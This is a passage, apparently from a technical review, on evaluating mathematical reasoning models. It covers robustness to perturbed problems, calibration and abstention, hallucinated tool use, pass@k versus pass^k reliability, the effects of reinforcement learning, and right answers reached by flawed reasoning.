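| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 | 13 of 171 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 | 18 of 251 |

The new problems were also harder by design, so the drop in the new-method column doesn't measure how often models missed the change. Repeating the original answer is more specific evidence of a missed change, and these repeats made up less than 10% of the errors for 15 of the 18 models. Their share was higher for o1-mini, mainly because it made fewer errors of other kinds.

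Counting how often a model repeats the original answer misses some failures. One problem asks for the probability that three people, chosen at random from ten around a table, sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. The rewrite puts the three in a speaking order and requires the second speaker to sit next to both the first and the third, which changes the answer to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced this to the old condition and answered 1/12, so the count would catch its error. Another problem asks for all integer solutions of an equation, while its rewrite changes the equation and asks for only the smallest solution. o1-mini solved the new equation correctly but gave both solutions, 10 and 13. The count would miss this error because o1-mini overlooked the change in the question without repeating the old answer.

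Huang and colleagues read 20 errors by each of these two models and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude's to such habits. Because the sample is so small, the true share for o1-mini could plausibly be from about 19% to 64%.

Huang and colleagues also showed models the original problem and its solution before the version that required a new method. This fixed 24 of o1-mini's errors and introduced 24 others, while for Claude 3.5 Sonnet it fixed 57 and introduced 27. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, since o1-mini solved the equation problem in only 15 of 20 attempts. Huang and colleagues suggest that naive fine-tuning on a narrow range of problems would also make models worse at noticing changes. If they are right, this could affect search-based preference training, but they did not test it.

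### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

The models in *MATH-Perturb* date from 2024 or earlier. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition that applied similar tests to newer models and challenged entrants to predict the failures. AIMO is the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for AI systems. The competition's stated purpose was to find out whether a model's internal workings reveal if its correct answer is robust. A method that detects robustness this way could help someone choose the more reliable of two equally accurate models.

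The organizers planned to use 180 competition problems, with 30 reserved for a secret test. Mathematicians wrote a program for each solution, so that the organizers could change the numbers and compute the new answer. They list seven kinds of rewrite:

- *rephrase*: the same problem in other words
- *rename*: new names for variables or people
- *domain*: the same mathematics in a different setting
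- *distract*: plausible but irrelevant information
- *typos*: harmless errors of typing or formatting
- *expert perturbations*: edits by a mathematician that keep the answer but exploit conventions or unstated assumptions
- *expert no-solution*: edits that make the problem unsolvable

The organizers' published examples include large drops in models' scores. Qwen3.5 and Qwen3-8B each fell from 100% to 10% on one problem when it was made unsolvable. GPT-5.2 fell from 100% to 60% on a rephrased problem, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 60% to 30% on a problem with typos. The organizers chose these examples to show that the rewrites can mislead models, so the drops don't indicate how often this happens.

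An entry to the competition is a program that receives a model and a problem and labels the model's answer "robust" or "spurious". The organizers first described an answer as spurious if most rewrites of the problem made the model fail. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) give a later rule, which they checked against all 82 published cases. The rule covers only problems whose original version the model always solves, and it uses the model's largest drop in accuracy across the seven kinds of rewrite. An answer is robust if that drop is at most 10 percentage points, spurious if it is at least 25, and unlabeled if it is in between.

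One bad result out of seven is therefore enough, so the label is sensitive to chance. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of responding correctly to any version of a problem, and happens to solve the original in all ten attempts. If it makes ten attempts at each of the seven kinds of rewrite, there is about a 40% chance that at least one kind will show a drop of 25 points or more. This is the selection error from the previous section, made worse by taking the largest of seven drops.

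The organizers planned to publish the final leaderboard on December 1, 2026, but no official results were available as of December 5. The competition's website, the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, lists a workshop on December 11.

### What one entry found

In November 2026, Ishraq and colleagues published an account of their entry. They had only 71 labeled cases, from 36 problems. Whenever two of the four small open models had labels for the same problem, the labels agreed (20 of 20 pairs). This suggests that fragility depends more on the problem than on the model. But the pairs overlap, and the rule had already removed the borderline cases, where disagreement is most likely.

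The difficulty probe is a method that predicts robustness from how hard a problem is. Qwen3.5-4B solved 497 olympiad problems, and the length of its reasoning served as the measure of difficulty. A linear formula fitted to this data estimates the length from a model's internal state just after it has read a problem. If the estimate is below a threshold, the probe predicts that the answer is robust.

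The probe was right on 28 of the 34 labeled cases from small models, compared with 18 for a fixed guess for each model and 24 for a rule based on the length of the problem text. This is not an independent test, because Ishraq and colleagues had used the same 34 cases to decide that easier problems should count as robust. On the competition's hidden validation cases, the probe got 10 of 14 right in the small-model track and 14 of 21 in the main track, only one and two more, respectively, than fixed guesses.

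The relation also reversed on other data. On the small models' competition problems, the probe rated a robust case as easier than a spurious one 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On 137 cases from the MATH benchmark, it did so only 35% of the time. The datasets also differed in which rewrites determined the labels. On MATH, moving the problem to a new setting determined most of them. In the olympiad sample, the unsolvable version determined the largest share, 43% across eight systems, but that figure is based on seven problems.

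Ishraq and colleagues tested whether models notice when an added contradiction makes a problem unsolvable. They used 164 human-verified rewrites of problems from the American Mathematics Competitions and allowed 16,000 tokens per attempt. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B did not point out the contradiction in any of its 274 samples, and in 44% it gave the answer to the original problem. Qwen3.5-4B ran out of tokens in 79% of its samples. It might have found more contradictions under the rules of the language-model competition, which allows up to 100,000 tokens.

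Another of their experiments supports this. Qwen was given contradictory rewrites of 177 olympiad problems, after solving each of the originals twice. With 32,000 tokens and a prompt that allowed it to decline, it found about a third of the contradictions. It found 23% of them in the fifth of the problems whose text was most predictable to it, and 39% in the least predictable fifth. A model may check a problem less carefully when it recognizes it, but the relation between predictability and finding the contradiction was weaker among problems of similar length, and no longer clearly different from zero.

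Ishraq and colleagues also examined one of the organizers' baseline methods, which predicts robustness from the internal state at one layer of the model. Its reported accuracy of 58.4% came from the best layer. The average over all layers was 50.1%, no better than guessing. When they chose the layer using separate data, accuracy was 55.2%.

### Measuring calibration error

To decline at the right times, a model needs some estimate of whether its answer is correct. Expected calibration error measures how far the model's confidence is from its accuracy. The tester sorts answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

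Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It is 95% confident in 60 of them, of which 48 (80%) are correct, and 50% confident in the other 40, of which 24 (60%) are correct. Confidence and accuracy differ by 15 points in the first group and 10 in the second, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13. The overconfidence error counts only the group where confidence exceeds accuracy, so it is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

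Calibration error can fall just because a model becomes more accurate. If a model reports 100% confidence in every answer, its calibration error equals its error rate. Raising its accuracy from 60% to 80% therefore cuts its calibration error from 0.4 to 0.2, even though its confidence still doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. Testers should also check whether correct answers get higher confidence than wrong ones.

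### Does reasoning training change calibration?

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, a group-based reinforcement learning method, and tested it on AIME 2024. Accuracy improved, but average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the overconfidence error rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

This is partly because a reward for correct answers alone encourages a model to guess when it is uncertain, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out. A guess with a 5% chance of success scores higher on average than a refusal, which scores zero. If a wrong answer instead loses one point and a correct one gains one, answering scores higher on average than refusing only when the chance of success is above 50%. First Proof (2026), a test of AI systems on research mathematics, introduced negative scores in its October round for this reason.

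Developers can also reward accurate confidence. One method has the model state its confidence q and subtracts (q − c)² from the reward, where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the chance of success is 60%, reporting q = 0.6 lowers the reward by 0.24 on average, while reporting q = 1 lowers it by 0.40, so the model gets a higher average reward by reporting the accurate figure.

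Ma, Wen and colleagues found that two methods of combining the rewards improved calibration but reduced accuracy compared with GRPO. They avoided the loss of accuracy by applying one reward to the reasoning and another to the stated confidence. The resulting model was about as accurate as one trained with GRPO, and its calibration error was 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the original model. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also reports that accuracy and calibration can improve together when the model has a separate output for confidence. Developers can therefore prevent much of the overconfidence that commonly results from training on correctness alone.

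### Does it make models less willing to decline?

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included questions with no definite answer. Two models trained for reasoning, s1 and one derived from DeepSeek-R1, declined unanswerable questions 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They often gave a definite answer even when their chain of thought indicated uncertainty. Allowing more reasoning tokens raised accuracy but generally reduced correct refusals further. Another language model judged whether each response was a refusal and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

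The same study followed the public checkpoints of Tulu 3 through training. Later training as a whole helped the model decline many kinds of question, but not questions with missing context. The reinforcement learning stage reduced refusals.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared seven reasoning models with versions tuned only to follow instructions, and traced the reasoning models' weakness on unanswerable questions to their reasoning training. These models identified the missing information early but kept reasoning for at least as long as they did on answerable questions. Rewarding shorter reasoning made them decline unanswerable questions more often. So part of their difficulty was in declining to answer after they had noticed the problem.

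Training a model to decline unsolvable problems can also make it decline problems it could have solved. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models that answer questions with the help of retrieved documents. Fine-tuning raised one 7-billion-parameter model's correct refusals from 57.0% to 89.7%, but the tuned model attempted only 42.7% of the answerable questions. The original model had correctly answered about half of the answerable questions that the tuned model declined. Reporting an improvement in refusals is therefore incomplete without the results on solvable problems.

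### Invented tools and what DPO did

An agent faces a similar choice when it lacks the tool for a task. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, October 2025) tested this with requests built around 296 tools, such as one that looks up the current time in a town. The model had either no tool or only an irrelevant one, so the correct response was to say it couldn't do the task. The model failed if it invented a tool and its output, or misused the irrelevant one.

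They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on tool-use tasks, with and without a required reasoning step before each action. They then tried two remedies on the version trained with reasoning: telling it not to use tools it hadn't been given, and training it with DPO. The first two columns give the percentage of responses that failed, and the last gives the average reward on ordinary tool-use tasks.

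| Version | No tool | Irrelevant tool | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| Trained without the reasoning step | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| Trained with the reasoning step | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |
| With reasoning, plus an instruction | 87.5 | 98.9 | 0.44 |
| With reasoning, plus DPO | 55.8 | 71.4 | 0.34 |

Failures also rose when Yin and colleagues trained the model only on GSM8K, which involves no tools, so practice with tools can't be the whole explanation. They conclude that the reasoning step is the main factor. But the version with that step also learned far more in training, as measured by reward, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of learning more.

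Newer models did much better when no tool was available. Qwen3-8B failed in 4.1% of these cases with its reasoning mode off and 5.4% with it on, a difference of only about four responses. With an irrelevant tool, its failure rate was 36.2% with reasoning off and 56.8% with it on.

In the DPO pairs, the preferred response admitted when the tool was missing instead of inventing a result, and used the tool when it was available instead of refusing. DPO greatly reduced the failures but also removed about half of the reward gained in training, and the model still failed more often than before any training. Yin and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable, but one DPO run on one model can't establish that.

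These pairs taught the model to decline because Yin and colleagues wrote that choice into them. Search-based preference pairs contain no such choice, so a developer who claims that training on them teaches a model to notice missing or contradictory premises should show results on unsolvable problems from before and after training.

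## Measuring consistency across repeated runs

A model can also solve a problem on one run and fail the same problem on another. To measure this, a tester gives the model the problem several times and checks whether every answer is right.

### Pass@k and pass^k

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, independently of its other attempts. The chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, and the chance that all k are, are then:

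- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
- pass^k = pᵏ

To score a whole benchmark, the tester calculates each measure for every problem and averages the results. With one attempt, both measures equal accuracy. As k grows, pass@k rises or stays the same, while pass^k falls or stays the same.

A tester doesn't know p, only that c of n attempts were correct. Using c/n in place of p overestimates pass^k on average. If a model solves a problem half the time, its true pass^4 is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. But a tester who makes four attempts and computes (c/4)⁴ will get 16.6% on average, because a lucky set of attempts raises the fourth power more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

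The unbiased estimates count groups of k attempts instead:

- pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, which is zero when n is less than k. The first fraction is the share of groups that contain only wrong answers, and the second is the share that contain only correct ones. In the example of four attempts, the pass^4 estimate is 1 when all four are correct, which happens one time in sixteen, and 0 otherwise. Its average is therefore 6.25%, which is the true value.

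Ten attempts can form 210 different groups of four. If eight of the attempts are correct, 70 of those groups contain only correct answers. The estimate of pass^4 is then 70/210, or 33%, while (8/10)⁴ would give 41%. The estimate of pass@4 is 100%, because with only two wrong answers, every group of four includes a correct one. Both estimates need at least k attempts per problem, and further attempts make them less noisy.

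### What the same accuracy can hide

The table gives the true values, in percent, for three invented models that all have 80% accuracy on 100 problems.

| Model | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 80 problems | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Always solves 60 and solves the other 40 half the time | 97.5 | 62.5 |
| Solves every problem 80% of the time | 99.8 | 41.0 |

Someone who can check answers and try again would prefer the bottom model, which almost always succeeds within four attempts. Someone who needs the same task done correctly four times in a row would prefer the top model.

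The top and bottom rows are the extremes. For a model with accuracy a, pass^k lies between aᵏ, when every problem is equally hard for it, and a, when it solves each problem either always or never. An accuracy gain therefore may not show whether reliability improved. The search-based training of Xie and colleagues raised accuracy on GSM8K from 75.9% to 80.7%. Pass^4 could have been between 33.2% and 75.9% before training and between 42.4% and 80.7% after it, so reliability over four runs could have risen a lot or fallen.

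### Easy questions, asked again and again

Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026) applies pass^k to whole problem families. Its 544 easy prompts, some with images, are grouped into 136 families of four closely related ones. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. A model attempts each prompt four times and passes a family only if all 16 answers are right.

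Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models using a strict score, which required every run and variant to be right, and a lenient score, which required one success in four attempts. The top five models scored 100% on the lenient score but averaged 85.8% on the strict one, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the strict score was 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points lower than the lenient score.

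A strict score of 85.8% is high for models that get 96% to 98% of single attempts right. If errors occurred at random, a model with 97% accuracy would pass only 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of the families, and one with 98% accuracy would pass 72%. The errors must therefore cluster in certain families. The models make no errors in most families, so they are less erratic than a reader might conclude from the strict score alone.

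Kelly and colleagues built each family of prompts from a seed prompt that at least one of five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, had answered incorrectly at least once in four attempts. Reviewers then kept only seeds on which a failure would look absurd. The scores therefore don't estimate how often models fail on ordinary easy questions. The selection may also bias comparisons with other models against the five whose errors were used to choose the seeds.

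Misreading images accounts for 73% of the remaining errors, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text and symbols. Evaluators who want to know whether a model reasons consistently in text should look at the text prompts separately.

### A direct test of preference training

*Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured pass^4 before and after preference training. Its models solve problems using Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. To show that "Tom sleeps" follows from "all cats sleep" and "Tom is a cat", the model writes the two premises in Z3's language and adds "Tom does not sleep". If Z3 reports that the conditions can't all hold, the conclusion follows. The model can call Z3 several times and correct its code before answering.

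The training data came from a teacher model, DeepSeek-v4 Flash, which usually attempted each problem three times. Ganguly and colleagues accepted a session if its final answer was correct and it had used the solver meaningfully. They fine-tuned three Qwen models on the accepted sessions, then trained them with DPO. Each preference pair contained an accepted session and one that had failed or had reached the right answer with weak support from the solver. Because the pairs compare whole sessions from plain sampling rather than branches of a tree search, the experiment tests preference training but not the value of search.

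The table gives the results in percent on 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks, with four attempts at each problem.

| Model and stage | Accuracy | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 85.6 | 97.0 | 64.1 |
| 4B, after fine-tuning | 96.0 | 99.5 | 89.2 |
| 4B, after DPO | 97.0 | 99.8 | 91.7 |
| 9B, before training | 94.8 | 99.4 | 85.8 |
| 9B, after fine-tuning | 97.2 | 99.7 | 92.3 |
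| 9B, after DPO | 97.7 | 99.8 | 93.4 |
| 27B, before training | 99.1 | 99.8 | 97.7 |
| 27B, after fine-tuning | 98.9 | 99.9 | 97.1 |
| 27B, after DPO | 99.5 | 100.0 | 98.6 |

The 4B model's pass^4 rose by 27.6 points, but some rise was inevitable once its accuracy went up. If every problem were equally hard for the model, pass^4 would equal the fourth power of accuracy and would have risen from 53.7% before training to 88.5% after it. That rise of 34.8 points is larger than the actual one.

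A fairer calculation allows for differences in difficulty between the problems. Before training, the model's accuracy of 85.6% meant that pass^4 could be anywhere from 53.7% to 85.6%, and it was about a third of the way up that range. After accuracy rose to 97.0%, the same relative position in the new range would have given a pass^4 of 91.3%. The actual figure was 91.7%, so the rise in accuracy accounts for about 27.2 points of the 27.6-point gain in pass^4. The same calculation gives 93.5% for the 9B model and 98.7% for the 27B model, each within about 0.1 points of the actual result.

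Training therefore made these models only about as consistent as one would expect from their accuracy, but they did become more reliable. About four-fifths of the untrained 4B model's wrong answers were on problems that it also solved at least once in four attempts, so its accuracy could rise far only if it solved these problems more regularly. After DPO, it solved 86.7% of these problems in all four attempts. Of the problems it had solved in all four attempts before training, it did so again for 96.5%, and some of the losses are probably due to chance variation in the new attempts.

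Part of the improvement came from the model learning to use the solver. Before training, 41.3% of the 4B model's calls to Z3 ended in an error, compared with 19.0% after DPO. Fixing malformed programs makes the system more reliable, but it doesn't necessarily make the reasoning behind them sounder.

Fine-tuning produced most of the 4B model's gain. DPO added 2.5 points of pass^4 on the pooled problems, but only 0.8 points when every benchmark counted equally. At 27B, fine-tuning slightly lowered pass^4, and DPO then raised it above its starting point.

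Ganguly and colleagues also compared DPO with further fine-tuning that used the same amount of compute. On five hard benchmarks kept out of training, the fine-tuned 4B model started with a pass^4 of 40.9%. DPO raised it to 43.9%, and further fine-tuning raised it to 44.0%. Accuracy was slightly higher with DPO, at 60.3% against 59.1%. On these benchmarks, the gain in reliability could therefore come from the extra training rather than from the preference pairs.

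Taking more samples from the untrained model was not a substitute for training. On 180 other problems, the model had a 65.7% chance of success with one attempt. With sixteen attempts, the same model's chance of succeeding at least once rose to 91.1%, but its chance of succeeding every time fell to 13.9%.

### How sharpening can make a model more reliable

Sharpening makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already reach, but it can also make the model less likely to solve hard problems. Suppose a model solves 50 familiar problems 60% of the time and 50 hard ones 5% of the time. After training, it solves the familiar ones 95% of the time and the hard ones 1% of the time.

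| Measure | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 32.5 | 48.0 |
| pass^4 | 6.5 | 40.7 |
| pass@64 | 98.1 | 73.7 |

The trained model is much better for someone who asks once and acts on the answer, and a count of newly solvable problems would miss this improvement. The untrained model is better for a mathematician with a proof checker and the budget for 64 attempts, so a tester should decide which use matters before choosing k.

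Most of the evidence on sharpening comes from reinforcement learning on checked answers. It applies to search-based preference training only by analogy, though both methods make reasoning paths that led to good results more likely.

### The dispute over new abilities

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for sharpening. It compares how models performed on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better when k was small, but the untrained models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, an untrained 32-billion-parameter model led by about nine points at k = 128.

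With so many attempts, some correct answers could be lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. The untrained model had produced at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the range of problems the untrained model solved on that benchmark, although the sample is small.

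They also found that distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's solutions, could extend the range of problems the weaker model solves. This fits their explanation, since the stronger model can supply reasoning that the weaker one would never have produced itself.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron*, got a different result with longer reinforcement learning. They took a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions and trained it on about 49,000 mathematics problems and 8,520 programming problems, moving to harder ones as it improved. On LiveCodeBench v6, a programming benchmark, the trained model scored about ten points higher than the starting model at every k from 1 to 1,024. Incorrect programs rarely pass a full set of tests by luck, so this is good evidence that the trained model could solve more problems within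 a realistic number of attempts.

The count of newly solved problems is weaker evidence. The trained model solved 23 problems on that benchmark that the starting model had missed in 64 attempts, but a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will miss it 64 times in a row more than half the time. The curve up to 1,024 attempts is more convincing because a model with that success rate would almost certainly solve the problem at least once.

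The order of training may explain some of the disagreement. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning at different stages. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model raised both accuracy and pass@32 on GSM8K. When it came after fine-tuning on the same questions, accuracy rose but pass@32 fell slightly. Bansal and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning left little to discover, so reinforcement learning mostly refined solutions the model had already seen.

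The order of training can't be the whole explanation. Yue and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models in their mathematics experiments, and the untrained models still outperformed the trained ones at large k. Chen, Yang and colleagues applied it after fine-tuning and saw no such reversal. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, which may be too few for the untrained model to match the trained one. Differences in the length of training and the difficulty of the problems could matter as much as the order.

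A restrictive prompt can also make sharpening look like a new ability. Lin, Fang and Yan (2026), in *Steepest Paths First*, trained Qwen3-0.6B for 100 steps with a prompt format that switches off the model's thinking stage. They then tested it on 250 of the harder MATH problems, both with thinking off and with thinking on. The table shows the results in percent.

| Model | Thinking | Accuracy | pass@64 | pass@256 |
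|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Off | 25.8 | 80.2 | 89.6 |
| After training | Off | 62.9 | 89.4 | 92.8 |
| Before training | On | 61.4 | 90.5 | 92.8 |
| After training | On | 68.6 | 91.5 | 93.2 |

With thinking off, training appeared to extend what the model could solve, but the untrained model did about as well once it was allowed to think. With thinking on for both versions, training raised accuracy by 7.2 points while pass@256 barely changed. Training also made the model more reliable by cutting the share of answers that hit the length limit from 9.6% to 1.6%. These figures come from one training run of a very small model, but they give an example of sharpening without a measurable loss in pass@k at large k.

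*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports the opposite pattern for Qwen3-14B. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. The test had only 30 problems, so the fall amounts to one fewer problem solved, 19 instead of 20.

Verma puts more weight on the ten problems that the untrained model never solved, all of which stayed unsolved after training. This is also weak evidence, because even if training had made one in ten such problems solvable, there would be about a 35% chance of seeing no success among ten. Verma used the result to cancel a longer training run, which is reasonable for a test that cost about three dollars. Verma also acknowledges that a different training method might extend what a model can solve.

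*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a theory of when a gain in accuracy must reduce success elsewhere. It treats a model as a mixture of strategies and training as a change in how often the model picks each one. Suppose one strategy solves 60 of 100 problems, another solves the other 40, and the model picks each half the time. Its accuracy is 50% and its pass@4 is 93.8%. If training makes it pick the first strategy 90% of the time, accuracy rises to 58% and pass@4 falls to 73.8%.

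The theory assumes that the same mixture applies to every problem. A model that learned to recognize which strategy a problem needs could improve on both measures. The theorem explains how the curves can cross, but whether they do for a given model depends on how well it learns to match strategies to problems.

A rise in accuracy after reinforcement learning doesn't by itself show that a model has gained new ability, and short training runs often leave the set of problems it can solve roughly unchanged. But the evidence doesn't support a general rule that reinforcement learning only makes models more reliable on problems they could already solve.

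### When sharpening locks in wrong answers

Training that instead rewards a model's most common answer, whether or not it is right, can raise accuracy and consistency while making the model always wrong on some problems. Suppose a model answers one problem correctly 40% of the time, and no single wrong answer is as common. On a second problem, it is correct 30% of the time but gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. If training makes it always give its most common answer, accuracy rises from 35% to 50%, and pass^4 rises from about 2% to 50%. But the model now always gets the second problem wrong, and asking again or taking a majority vote can't reveal the mistake.

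*Beyond Sharpening* (2026) shows that ordinary accuracy contains some of this pressure. Let q(a) be the probability of answer a, and let q* be the probability of the correct one. Accuracy is q*, which one can split into two parts:

q* = [q* − ½ Σ q(a)²] + ½ Σ q(a)²

The sum runs over all possible answers. The part in brackets is half the Brier score, which rewards a model for giving each answer a probability that matches its chance of being right. The last term is half the probability that two independent attempts agree, whether or not they are correct.

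If the correct answer has a probability of 70% and six wrong answers have 5% each, the squared probabilities sum to 0.505. A version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation gives a correct attempt a credit of 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. About two-thirds of that credit, 0.70 − 0.505 = 0.195, comes from the agreement term and so rewards agreement.

This pressure is harmless as long as the rewards track correctness. When the model never produces the correct answer, every attempt gets the same reward, the two parts cancel, and training has no effect on that problem. An accurate check of the final answer therefore makes the model's most common wrong answer neither more nor less likely in this case, whereas training on the Brier score alone would make recurring wrong answers less likely.

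Training can reinforce a model's wrong answers when the reward doesn't depend on the right answer. Lin and colleagues trained a copy of their model to reproduce its own most common answer to each problem, which was correct 62.7% of the time. After 100 steps, its accuracy was 16.9 points higher than before training, but its pass@32 was 4.9 points lower. On 82 problems that the untrained model had not solved in 32 attempts, the share of attempts that gave its most common wrong answer rose from 22% to 36%. Training on correct answers reduced that share to 13%.

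Tracking the model's average uncertainty over its next token, a common warning sign, would not have revealed this. The average hardly changed because the choice of answer depends on a few tokens among thousands of routine ones.

The same experiment shows that training with accurate rewards can steer a model away from its most common answer when that answer is wrong. On 121 problems, the untrained model's most common answer was wrong, but the correct answer appeared at least once in 32 attempts. Training with rewards based on the true answers raised accuracy on these problems by 49.9 points and cut the share of attempts that gave the original wrong answer from 28% to 11%. If training had only reinforced the model's most common answers, that share would have risen.

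Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, compared rewarding models for correct answers with rewarding them for text to which the original model assigned high probability, which requires no answer key. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-3B reached 63.5% at its best checkpoint with the likelihood reward but fell to 19.6% by the end of training. With rewards for correct answers, it finished at 66.9%. The likelihood reward favored short texts, which probably caused much of the drop. The paper reports only single-attempt accuracy for these comparisons, so the results show that an answer key helps, but not whether training with one adds new abilities.

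Search-based preference training can reinforce either correct answers or the model's common mistakes, depending on how steps are scored. When an answer key determines most of a step's value, the preference pairs should favor correct paths even where the model usually takes a wrong one. When the model judges its own steps, as in the tree-of-thought method of Zhang and colleagues, it may rate a common mistake as the better choice and then learn to repeat it. A tester can check for this by taking problems the model never solved before this training and comparing how often its most common wrong answer appears before and after. Using fresh attempts from both versions avoids the selection error described earlier. If that wrong answer becomes more common while accuracy rises on other problems, the training has made the model more consistent but has also entrenched some of its errors.

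## Checking the reasoning steps as well as the answer

A model can give the correct answer in every run and still reach it by a bad argument. This misleads anyone who relies on the steps, such as a student or a mathematician, and the same argument may fail on the next problem. A tester has to check the steps to find such cases.

### How a wrong argument reaches a right answer

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a small Qwen model they had trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards based only on final answers. Four annotators read solutions in which the model reached the correct answer by faulty reasoning, and sorted the faults into six kinds.

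| Fault | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped condition | Divides by x without checking that x isn't 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Unproved pattern | Checks n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserts the rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes the correct x = 1003 after steps that don't lead to it | 21 |
| Unproved assumption | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
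| Harmless slip | Gets x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

The two bakery errors that cancel would count as a numerical coincidence. Some of these faults are much worse than others. A teacher might overlook an unchecked division, but a miracle step leaves the answer with no support.

Mang and colleagues suspect that the model often has the answer before it works out an argument. They had it answer without writing out any reasoning and looked at its 64 most probable answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems where the model's solution had miracle steps and 63% of those where it had other faults. On AIME, where answers run from 0 to 999, 64 random guesses would include the correct answer only about 6% of the time. Memorization would explain these results, but so would an ability to guess roughly what the answer should look like.

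Guessing is easier when the question lists the options. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) examined outputs in which the choice, the reasoning or both were wrong. On one set of true/false questions, about 96% of such outputs from Google's Gemma model had the right choice but wrong reasoning. A model can also make a small calculation error and still choose the right option because that option is closest to its result.

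### How often it happens

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early measurement of how often correct answers come with faulty reasoning. Experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics looked for the first faulty step in solutions by open Qwen and Llama models. They found an error in 3.5% of the solutions with correct final answers on GSM8K and 18.8% on MATH. The rate was much higher on harder, olympiad-level problems, at 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

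These models are now old. The percentages also depend on what counts as an error, and Zheng and colleagues counted missing justifications as well as wrong calculations. They discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because the experts couldn't agree, so the figures describe the clearer cases.

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports much higher rates for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Between 50% and 69% of their correct answers had flawed reasoning, and even on GSM8K the rates ranged from 44% to 63%. But "flawed" means a score below 0.8 on a scale of reasoning quality. The gap between 3.5% and 44% on GSM8K is probably too large to come from the models alone, so the *ProcessBench* experts would likely have passed many of the answers that scored below 0.8.

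Stronger models also make these errors. Mang and colleagues collected 32 questions where all the correct answers they had from the small Qwen model relied on faulty reasoning. On these questions, they found faulty reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. They chose questions likely to produce such faults, so the rates on ordinary problems should be lower.

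*GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about a supplied text, found that 49.5% of solutions with at least one unfaithful step still ended in the correct answer. This figure is not directly comparable to those from *ProcessBench*, because it is the share of faulty solutions that reach the correct answer, while the *ProcessBench* figures are the share of solutions with correct answers that contain a faulty step. Suppose 10 of 100 solutions contain a faulty step, 5 of those 10 reach the correct answer, and so do all of the other 90. The first share is then 5 out of 10, or 50%, and the second is 5 out of 95, or about 5%.

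### Scoring answers and scoring proofs

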